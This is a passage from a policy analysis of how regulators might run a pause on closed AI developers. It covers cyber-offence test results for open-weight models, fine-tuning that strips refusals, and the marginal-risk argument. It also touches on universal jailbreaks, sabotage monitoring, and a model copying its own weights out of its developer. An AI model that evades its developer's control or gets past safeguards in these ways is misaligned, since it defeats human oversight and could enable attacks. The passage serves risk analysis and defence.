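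If a regulator wrongly decides that the open model has reached the threshold, it may drop the pause as pointless and allow the sale of a closed model that would give attackers something new. It might also restrict, for no benefit, an open model that hospitals and researchers use. If it wrongly decides that the open model is below the threshold, it tells defenders that they have months to prepare when attackers already have the ability. It also keeps closed developers from releasing their models when the protection that justified the pause is largely gone.

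The standard of proof should depend on what the regulator is about to do. Warning defenders does little harm even if the model turns out to be weaker, so the regulator should warn them as soon as U reaches T − δ. It should cancel a pause on the grounds that the ability is already out only if L is at least T − δ. If the result is unsettled, the regulator can keep the pause and warn defenders.

### Kimi K3

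UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026 and updated it on 12 August. Most of their evidence on exploit-building came from ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It gives partial credit for milestones, from crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they want on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

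K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 (49%). All of K3's 32% is therefore credit for earlier stages. The upper limit on K3's true rate of code execution is about 9%, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But all 41 tasks come from a single piece of software, so the result might not carry over to easier targets.

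The two institutes also ran K3 ten times on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models. K3 finished the attack once, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times out of ten.

Whether K3 was at the threshold depends on how someone had written it.

| Possible threshold | Kimi K3's result | Where that puts K3 |
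|---|---|---|
| Finishes "The Last Ones" at least once in ten runs | 1 in 10 | At the threshold |
| Finishes it in at least half of runs | 1 in 10 (interval 0.3% to 45%) | Below, but the interval nearly reaches 50% |
| Achieves arbitrary code execution on at least a quarter of the ExploitBench tasks | 0 in 41 (interval 0% to 9%) | Clearly below |
| Solves a hardened network such as Zero Energy | None reported by AISI | Unknown |

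UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. A success rate of one in ten could be enough for some attackers. If each attempt is independent and succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give 90%. Failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders, whereas the simulated network "The Last Ones" has no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's low reliability would therefore protect a well-monitored bank much more than an unmonitored small firm.

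K3 is probably near a threshold for attacking whole networks and below one for building advanced exploits, but it would be a mistake to treat it as safely below both. The two institutes reported results only for K3 as Moonshot made it, without further training, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability also rests on ExploitBench alone, so its confidence interval is wider than those of the other models.

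Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* provides similar evidence. Irregular, a security company, ran K3 on its own servers and found that it was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Among models with public results, closed models first solved these challenges in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest suite, which tests whether models can find new weaknesses in real software.

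### GLM-5.2 and the choice of test

The choice of test can also determine whether two models count as comparable, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows. Besides ExploitBench, CAISI used CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, each with a standard error of about three points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 17 points. If the regulator had set δ at ten points, it could not have told from this test whether GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.8.

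On ExploitBench, the interval for the difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 runs from about 14 to 19 points, so GLM-5.2 is clearly outside a ten-point margin. A regulator whose threshold was based on exploit-building could say with some confidence that GLM-5.2 had not reached Opus 4.8's level, but would need more data if the threshold was based on hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the puzzles, so GLM-5.2 was well short of the strongest closed models on both tests.

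Private companies have since tested newer open models, which look much closer to closed ones. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a WIRED story, describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73% of the objectives, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted-access OpenAI model, completed 81%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model scored 21 out of 31 and OpenAI's scored 27. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

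In another test, the Israeli firm A Security planted weaknesses in web applications it had built for the test, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each application had 14 weaknesses, so 93% and 86% differ by one weakness. A Security tested the closed models as commercial products, and if their filters blocked some of the work, the ranking understates their ability. Both companies' tests are good reasons for a regulator to run its own, but neither would be enough to declare that an open model has reached a threshold.

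### What further training added to gpt-oss

The tests above measure a model as its maker released it, but an attacker can train the weights further. Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how capable such training could make it.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could collect specialised data and continue training an existing model but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI then played the attacker, using its most effective training methods. It produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and performed about as well as before on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. It also produced versions with extra training in biology and in cyberattack.

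OpenAI compared these versions with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A model weaker than o3 must also be below High, so OpenAI didn't need to work out exactly where the threshold is. This would not work with a reference model that had crossed the threshold, because a weaker model could still be above the threshold too.

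In biology, the further-trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On four more tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It still fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The gain came partly from the model no longer refusing and partly from greater ability.

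Cyber training raised the model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. None of the other methods OpenAI tried for improving the model's performance added more than four points. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches, which extra hacking practice did not fix. Removing refusals could not help because the model had never refused cyber tasks.

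According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training. OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. OpenAI started from a near-final checkpoint, a version of the model saved shortly before release. It says that this version and the released one have similar abilities, so an attacker with the released weights would start with a similarly capable model. But few attackers would have OpenAI's training software or internal data.

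The study may also understate what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, and they did not add back the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold. They also did not give the rival open models the same further training, so gpt-oss looks stronger beside them than it would in a fair comparison.

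### What further training added to GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 makes it hard to defend the assumption that further training adds only a few points in cyber, which a regulator might reasonably make from the gpt-oss study alone. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both share a base model, meaning the model before post-training, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3."

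*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, reports a gain of about seven points over GLM-5.2 on CyberGym, the vulnerability-finding test, and a score of 54.4% against 24.4% on ExploitBench. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 itself, and its notes describe that run but not the one behind GLM-5.2's ExploitBench figure. If the set-ups differed, that could explain some of the 30-point rise. A difference in set-up could also explain some of the 22-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which scored 32% when the two governments tested it.

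Independent evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3 improved, but not the exact size of the improvement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports a seven-point rise over GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis general index, to 60. Barry found that GLM-5.3 also became the strongest open model on Epoch's cyber index. Neither result confirms that its exploit-building score doubled. To check that, a regulator would have to run both models in the same set-up.

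According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model improved most at building exploits, and the article says these gains went beyond what Z.ai had intended. A regulator therefore can't infer a new version's dangerous abilities from what its maker was trying to improve. It has to test for all of them again, even if the maker presents the new version as a better coding assistant.

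Outsiders may not have had the same starting point as Z.ai. They have been able to download the finished GLM-5.2 since June. If Z.ai continued training from that version, as the newsletter article suggests, anyone with enough computing power could have started from the same place. If Z.ai instead went back to the base model and repeated the post-training on a larger scale, outsiders with only the finished GLM-5.2 could not have. Z.ai's statement that the models share a base model is consistent with both possibilities.

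Even with the right checkpoint, outsiders would have struggled to copy the training. It used so many varied simulated workspaces that Z.ai's developers could not build them all by hand, so the company had AI agents build some. A criminal group would find copying this training much harder than removing refusals, but another AI laboratory could do it. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro also improved through this kind of training, and noze describes the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

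### How much to allow for further training

The gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 results are not directly comparable. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a 2025 model, on 264 hacking puzzles, and it often failed for general reasons, such as misjudging how long a command would take. Z.ai trained its model on long software tasks as well as cyber tasks, so it probably improved both hacking skill and general persistence, which gpt-oss lacked. If so, further training will improve models more when they can already work through long tasks, and today's leading open models are much better at this than gpt-oss was.

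The allowance should depend on who would do the training. If the regulator is worried about small criminal groups, it can test a version of the model without refusals and add only a small allowance for cyber capability. If it is worried about a group with a budget in the millions, the best approach is to repeat OpenAI's experiment on the open model. A government institute could do this itself or commission a laboratory, and it would have to keep the resulting weights as secure as a closed model's. If the regulator is worried about the open model's own maker or a rival laboratory, it has to assume that a gain like GLM-5.3's is possible within a few months.

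In the notation above, the regulator adds an allowance a to U, the upper end of the interval, and clears the model only if U + a is less than T − δ. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 60 on some exploit-building test and δ is 5, so the cutoff is 55, and that an open model scores 32 with an interval from 29 to 35. With an allowance of 4 points, roughly the most that OpenAI gained from any of its extra cyber methods, the upper end becomes 39 and the regulator can clear the model. An allowance of 30 points, about the rise that Z.ai reports, brings it to 65, so the regulator can't clear the model.

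A positive result that depends on the larger allowance shows that somebody could bring the model to the threshold, but a regulator shouldn't use it to declare that the model is there today. It is a reason to warn defenders and test again soon, but not to cancel a pause as pointless. A finding that an open model is below the threshold should carry a date. GLM-5.2 had been out for 59 days when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so a result more than two months old may already describe a superseded version.

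Regulators also need to watch unofficial versions. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, and people may train others that they never publish. A regulator can't test them all, but it can test the maker's latest version and any published version whose developers claim better cyber or biological ability, and use the allowance to cover the unpublished ones.

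## Judging how much risk a closed model adds to what is already available

Once a regulator has tested the leading open model, a closed developer facing a pause can argue that releasing its own model would add very little risk, because anyone can already download one that does much the same. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Those tools are the baseline, and much of the argument is about which ones to include.

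Researchers first developed the method for judging added risk to study what open-weight models add to a world that already has closed models and search engines. For a triggered pause, a regulator can use it to judge what closed models add to a world that already has open-weight ones, but some of the method's assumptions then stop holding.

### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging how much misuse risk open models add. Suppose a closed developer's new model has crossed a cyberattack threshold, and the developer says the finding is irrelevant because an equivalent model is available for free.

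The regulator first identifies the threat by naming the attackers, their resources and how they would use the model. "Cyberattack" is too broad. Kapoor and colleagues treat finding software vulnerabilities and writing malware as separate threats, and note that researchers often lump them together. A usable description might be "a small criminal group that has bought a stolen password and wants to take over a hospital's network."

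The regulator then estimates the existing risk. Criminals broke into hospital networks before AI models could help them, and attackers have long had free tools such as Metasploit, which automates parts of a break-in. Kapoor and colleagues leave open models out of this step because they want to know what open models add. In a triggered pause, the regulator has to include open models, at the strength an attacker could reach by modifying them.

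The third step is to list existing defences, such as security patches, layers of protection that limit the damage from one failure, and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. Two experts who agree about what a model can do can still disagree about the risk if one thinks hospitals install patches within a week and the other thinks they take six months.

The regulator looks for evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step. This is evidence that the group would do more harm with the closed model than with what it already has. A difference in benchmark scores is a start, but an experiment that gives some people the open model and others the closed one would be much better. The fifth step is to estimate how easily defenders could adapt, and the sixth is to write down the uncertainties and assumptions in the assessment.

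Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models added risk, though this did not make them wrong. In their own preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could run open image models on a phone, fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and easily get round any guardrails.

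Kapoor and colleagues' judgement on cybersecurity is now out of date. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models have since become able to turn published security fixes into working attacks. A pause that cuts off everyone's access to closed models would also invalidate the assumption about defenders.

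Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, and in a triggered pause the choice depends on which models the pause removes. If closed developers must hold back new models but can keep selling old ones, the old ones belong in the baseline, because some attackers are already getting around their safeguards. If the pause also withdraws the old models, they don't belong in the baseline, and a developer can't defend its own release by pointing to a rival's model that the pause has withdrawn.

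Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks or consider the harm of not releasing. That harm can be large. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. A regulator who finds a small but real marginal risk still has to ask whether it justifies a disruption of that size.

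### The American government's version

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, adopted the idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), a report President Biden had requested. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor open models, partly by measuring how far they lag behind closed ones.

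The *AI Model Weights* chapter of NTIA's report gives three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater for a model with widely available weights than for a similar closed model. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and much smaller AI models. And it must come from future releases and add to the risk from models already released, because nobody can take those back.

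All three conditions can be reversed for a closed model, but reversing the first causes a problem. Suppose the best available model scores 80 on some dangerous ability, and a closed developer and an open one each release a model that scores 100 in the same week. Each developer can correctly say that its model adds nothing to the other's, yet together they have raised the best available score by 20 points. To avoid this, the regulator has to compare both models with what was available before either was released.

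NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and says governments should manage the risks of both open and closed models. It uses marginal risk to argue against treating open models more strictly than comparable systems, not to argue that a dangerous model is acceptable because a similar one exists.

NTIA also points out that most research on model capabilities uses models already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after the model is out. A threshold finding in a closed laboratory can come before release, which is a good reason to settle the marginal-risk question before the developer starts selling the model.

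### When a developer says a similar model is free

The claim can be written as a formula, which shows how much it takes for granted. Let P_C be an attacker's chance of success with the closed model, P_O the chance with the best open model, and P_B the chance with neither. Let u be the share of attackers who can get the open model running, and q the share who can get past the closed model's safeguards. An attacker who is stopped by the safeguards falls back on the open model or, failing that, on older tools. The added chance of success for an average attacker is then

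q × [u(P_C − P_O) + (1 − u)(P_C − P_B)]

The developer argues that P_O is close to P_C. The whole expression is then small only if u is also close to one, or q is close to zero. The table uses invented numbers, with P_C at 60% and P_B at 2% throughout.

| Situation | P_O | u | q | Extra successes per 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim: open model nearly equal and usable by everyone | 55% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
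| Open model much weaker than claimed | 10% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Nearly equal, but few attackers can run it | 55% | 30% | 100% | 42 |
| As above, with safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten | 55% | 30% | 10% | 4 |
| As above, after a way past the safeguards spreads | 55% | 30% | 80% | 34 |

Whether an open model is equal to a closed one depends on the target as well as the model. Judging by its one success in ten runs on the simulated network, Kimi K3 trails the best closed models by 50 percentage points or more against a well-monitored bank that would notice the first failure. Against a small firm that notices nothing, the gap shrinks to about ten points after 22 attempts, so the developer's claim that the models are equal is much stronger there. For that claim to hold, the two models must also be equal in the ability named in the threshold.

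**What does it cost to run?** The low price per attempt helps the developer's case, but setting up a large open model can be an obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues note that people run open models on their own machines, on general cloud services, and on platforms that specialise in hosting models. The specialised hosts know which model each customer is using, so they could arrange some monitoring with the developer. An attacker who wants to avoid that has to pay for private servers and know how to run them. A regulator can't say whether the cheap version is available to the named attackers without knowing what they could spend.

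The value of u depends partly on who can use the open model. A closed model on general sale needs only an account and a browser, while an open one may need someone who can install it, remove its refusals and connect it to hacking tools. If the threshold concerns professional criminals, u may already be close to one, but it could be much lower if the threshold concerns people without training in biology who want to make a weapon. A low u can rise quickly. Kapoor and colleagues observe that once somebody publishes a model fine-tuned to make fake sexual images, people with no expertise can use it easily. The same could happen with a ready-made hacking service built on an open model, so the regulator should look for such services before relying on a low u.

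**Do the closed model's safeguards work?** Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer, and advise checking how well its safeguards work. In cybersecurity, even a good filter has trouble telling defenders from attackers, because both make the same requests to find vulnerabilities. A strict filter will turn away some defenders, as happened to Hugging Face while it was investigating the July attack.

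In the formula, strong safeguards make the added risk small even if the closed model is far better than anything free. A developer with good safeguards therefore has a better argument than pointing to free equivalents, and the regulator should ask for it. The regulator can also demand a test of the safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives one possible standard. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer, mostly to show how a company could follow the EU's code of practice, and does not present it as an ideal policy. For chemical and biological weapons, the imaginary developer must verify that experts can't find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for nearly any request, in thousands of hours of trying.

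The formula treats the ability to run an open model and the ability to defeat a filter as unrelated, but the same skilled people probably have both. If unskilled attackers can do neither, the third row of the table overstates the added risk, because most of its 42 extra successes come from people who can't run the open model but get past the filter. A regulator with enough data should estimate q separately for skilled and unskilled attackers.

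### Misuse and loss of control

The formula describes an attacker who chooses among tools and can switch to a free one, which is the right picture for a misuse threshold. If an open model is as capable as the closed one, usable by the people the regulator is worried about, and just as hard to guard against, then restricting the closed model does little to stop them. The regulator may still want the developer to strengthen its safeguards, but the case for stopping the release is much weaker.

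Loss-of-control risk is different because nobody is choosing between the laboratory's model and a free one. The laboratory's model has access to the laboratory's computers, its code and the training of its next model, which a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on an outside server does not. Kapoor and colleagues exclude takeover by AI systems from their framework in a footnote, so a developer who cites the framework on a loss-of-control threshold is applying it outside its scope.

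METR's draft times its requirements according to the risk. For cyberattack, the hypothetical developer must have identity checks for users, monitoring and refusal training before external deployment. For a model that could sabotage the developer's own work, most of the requirements apply before internal deployment. They include automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, limited permissions for AI agents, human approval of high-stakes decisions, and searches of code and training data for signs of sabotage. For a model that could speed up AI research, the developer must also have a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model won't sabotage the company or cause an unsafe acceleration. Both a governance board and an outside organisation must approve it. The measures against sabotage and unsafe acceleration remain just as useful when somebody publishes a similar model.

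Freely available models can add a danger of their own, but it doesn't replace the danger from a closed laboratory. Suppose ten laboratories outside the pause each have an independent 5% chance of a serious loss-of-control accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 40%. If an eleventh laboratory with the same risk also continues, that chance rises to about 43%, so pausing it removes about three percentage points of risk. This is less than the five points it would remove if the other ten didn't exist, but only because one of them might have an accident anyway. Treating the laboratories as substitutes would wrongly imply that pausing the eleventh removes almost no risk.

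These numbers would be less favorable to the pause if the other laboratories became less careful, or if a pause gave one of them the lead. This argument about competition requires evidence about what the rivals would do, and a benchmark showing that a free model scores about the same doesn't provide it.

Some thresholds cover danger both inside the laboratory and from outside access. METR's draft defines its AI research threshold partly by whether a model can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more. A model at that level might cause trouble inside the laboratory. It might also help outsiders who buy access to it train dangerous models of their own, a scenario METR lists. A free equivalent reduces the added risk only for this second danger. The regulator can therefore accept the developer's argument about outside access but reject it for training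 and internal use. It might then allow sales of an existing version while keeping further training under a pause.

### How small steps can pass a threshold

Even for misuse, judging each release against what is already available can let models pass a regulator's threshold in small steps. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some test, the best available model scores 80, and a rule allows any release that scores at most 5 points above the best available model. A release at 85 becomes the new baseline, which allows a release at 90, then 95, 100 and 105. The fifth release is over the threshold, though every release followed the rule.

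This is the ratchet objection to marginal risk. The ratchet doesn't require anyone to cheat, and it works faster if testers have trouble telling a gain of 5 from a gain of 8, as they would on many of the tests described earlier. It also gives a great deal of influence to the least careful developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can publish, after very little evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The careful company's model then adds less risk to what is already available.

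A regulator could fix the baseline at a given date. If the best model scored 80 on that date and the allowed margin is 5 points, no later release may score above 85, whatever else has come out since. This prevents successive releases from raising the limit, but it also ignores real changes in what is available. If a developer outside the agreement publishes a model that scores 100, holding closed developers to 85 does not protect against people who have downloaded that model.

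Another possibility is a cumulative limit, under which all releases since the date may add a total of, for example, 10 points. The models at 85 and 90 would be allowed and the one at 95 would not. The allowance is hard to divide. If whoever releases first uses it up, companies have a reason to hurry, and a regulator who reserves part of it for each company has to decide which companies deserve a share. Points also don't represent equal amounts of risk. A step from 80 to 85 may change nothing for an attacker, while a step from 95 to 100 may let a novice complete an attack.

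A ban on citing one's own earlier releases sounds fairer, and it would stop a single developer from climbing its own ladder. Two developers can still climb together:

1. The first releases a model at 85.
2. The second cites it and releases one at 90.
3. The first cites that and releases one at 95.
4. The second releases one at 100, and the first follows at 105.

Distillation makes it even harder to enforce a ban on closed developers citing their own earlier releases as evidence that a new model adds little risk. An open model trained on a closed developer's outputs is partly that developer's work, so a developer that cites it as a free equivalent is partly citing its own earlier release.

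METR's draft contains another possible reply, although METR wrote it for a different purpose. It lets the hypothetical developer do a lighter assessment of a new model that is no more capable than a "safe reference model", within a negligible margin of error. A reference model must have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have passed a complete risk assessment. A model that got only the lighter assessment doesn't qualify, so small increases can't add up without another full assessment. The developer must also have seen enough of the reference model to judge it, which for another company's model means access to its weights and training details. Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data, so few of their models would qualify. Finally, the developer must have no reason to think the reference model poses unacceptable risks, so it can't use one unsafe model to justify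 another.

Combining these replies would probably work better than any one of them. The regulator could fix the baseline at a date and raise it only after somebody outside the agreement has published a model's weights and tests have confirmed what the model can do. A closed model on sale would not raise the baseline, because its developer can withdraw it. Members of the agreement then couldn't justify each new increase in risk by pointing to one another's products. They could still complain, with some justification, that one reckless outsider can raise the baseline for everybody, but pausing the members wouldn't remove the risk the outsider had already added.

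### Rules that let open models set the bar

Governments and companies have already written versions of the marginal-risk argument into rules. How well each rule works depends mostly on what it lets a developer stop doing.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary text that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their most capable models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download.

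The exemption makes sense for theft, because a criminal gains nothing by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It is also narrow. It doesn't cover a model that is slightly better than the open one, so it doesn't create the ladder described above. It also releases the developer only from the security commitment. Signatories still have to assess the model's risks, adopt safety measures, report to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents.

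But the commitment does not specify which capabilities count. A developer could claim the exemption because its closed model scores below K3.1 Pro on a general index, even if the model is stronger in biology. A regulator should grant the exemption only if a single open model is better in every dangerous ability, preferably when the closed model is tested with its refusals removed, since a thief would remove them.

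The exemption also causes a problem when the risk is loss of control. METR's draft repeats the exemption and counts protection against self-exfiltration, a model copying its own weights out of the company, among the security measures, so an exempt model would lose that protection too. This hardly matters if the worry is what outsiders could do with the escaped weights, because they could download something better. But a better free model elsewhere doesn't reduce the danger from a system that evades its developer's control and keeps operating with stolen passwords. A regulator running a pause triggered by a loss-of-control finding should therefore not accept the exemption as a reason to relax security inside the paused laboratory. The exemption would also become easier to claim as the pause went on, because open models would keep improving while the paused model did not.

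In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Exporting their weights to any destination required a licence. BIS would presume approval for companies based in 18 listed countries and territories, including the United States, and denial for all others.

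BIS did not control published weights, or closed models trained with fewer operations than the most compute-heavy published one, so open releases could raise the threshold for control. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would stop being controlled that day. Developers could also add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of further training to an open model, or a quarter of the operations used for the most advanced open model if that was higher. The release in this example would raise that allowance to 7.5 × 10²⁵.

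Unlike the EU, BIS compared models by the computing power used to train them, not by their ability. An inefficient developer could therefore publish a huge but mediocre model and exempt a much better closed model from the export control. The rule also had no fixed threshold that applied regardless of which open models were released, and no limit on how far a single release could raise the threshold. A company could decide for itself whether the exclusion covered its model, or ask BIS.

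*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, set security conditions for companies that wanted special approval to run large data centres abroad. They had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices, limit the rate at which data could leave, and have either guards patrolling around the clock or a detection system that brought a response within 15 minutes. A final clause exempted the intentional publication of weights from all these conditions, so a company required to guard weights against theft could still post them online.

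BIS never enforced the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told officials not to enforce it, and lists the control on weights among the rule's contents. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Trump administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The article describes it as a rule on chip licences and doesn't mention weights, so a developer who holds controlled weights should check the new rule's text. For regulators drafting a pause, the floating line is still a useful example of a mistake to avoid.

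In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds, OpenAI said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

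The last condition is useful if the rival is a closed company with its own safeguards. It requires almost nothing if the rival has published its weights, because a model with any filter at all is better protected than one whose refusals anyone can remove. The main constraint is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges whether that condition is met. The clause also has no fixed baseline date or cumulative limit, so a series of small adjustments could each pass. An agreement on a triggered pause would need to say whether it overrides clauses like this one, and its drafters should check the current version, since companies revise these policies often.

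Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Whether Anthropic pauses now depends on how close its competitors are, as well as on its own model and safeguards.

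For misuse, a decision not to pause can be defended on grounds of marginal risk, since attackers could use a rival's equally capable model anyway. For loss of control, a competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's own training any safer, so the defence has to be that a pause by one careful company would leave less careful ones in front. A triggered pause weakens that defence because it stops the closed rivals at the same time. The open-weight developer outside the agreement would continue, and whether Anthropic would still have a significant lead over it depends on the ability measured. The lead is a few months in some kinds of cyberattack and unknown in biology.

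## Working out what a pause on closed developers buys

The preparation window is the part of the lag that defenders can use to fix weaknesses before a dangerous ability is available without safeguards. A pause on closed developers can protect that window or shorten it, depending on what open-weight developers do during the pause.

### Benefits, limits and costs

If closed developers pause after reaching one dangerous capability, they reach the next one later, and until then nobody has it unless an open developer gets there first. The delay also gives closed developers time to test filters, fix security holes and improve monitoring before they have a stronger model to control. If the pause withdraws closed models from sale as well, other developers can no longer train on their outputs.

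A pause cannot take back Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, or stop people outside the agreement from training them further. The extra time also helps only if defenders use it. A hospital with an unpatched server is no safer after three months unless it patches the server.

Defenders lose a useful tool if the pause covers access, and closed developers lose part of their lead. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that his main fear is an authoritarian government building stronger models than the United States, and that whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to that fear. Anyone who shares it will count a shorter American lead as a loss even if no open model crosses a threshold. A regulator concerned only with misuse can ignore the lost lead, but a government deciding whether to join the pause probably won't.

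### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should plan around the lag before dangerous abilities spread instead of trying to prevent their spread indefinitely. Chip controls can hold back the strongest models of the day, because training them takes an enormous computing cluster. They work much less well against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, so inspectors who started with a few enrichment plants would end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land.

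Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive software with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

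*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there is a buffer. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people reach the old level (the access effect) and lets the biggest spenders reach a higher one (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to find a dangerous ability first, and others reach it after a delay that the paper calls a critical period.

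Pilz and colleagues also consider an earlier proposal that leading developers pause together when they find an ability they judge too dangerous. They think this would probably work only while few developers have the ability, because more developers would gain it through the access effect during a long pause. Preventing that would take global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and they doubt even these measures could fully control the spread.

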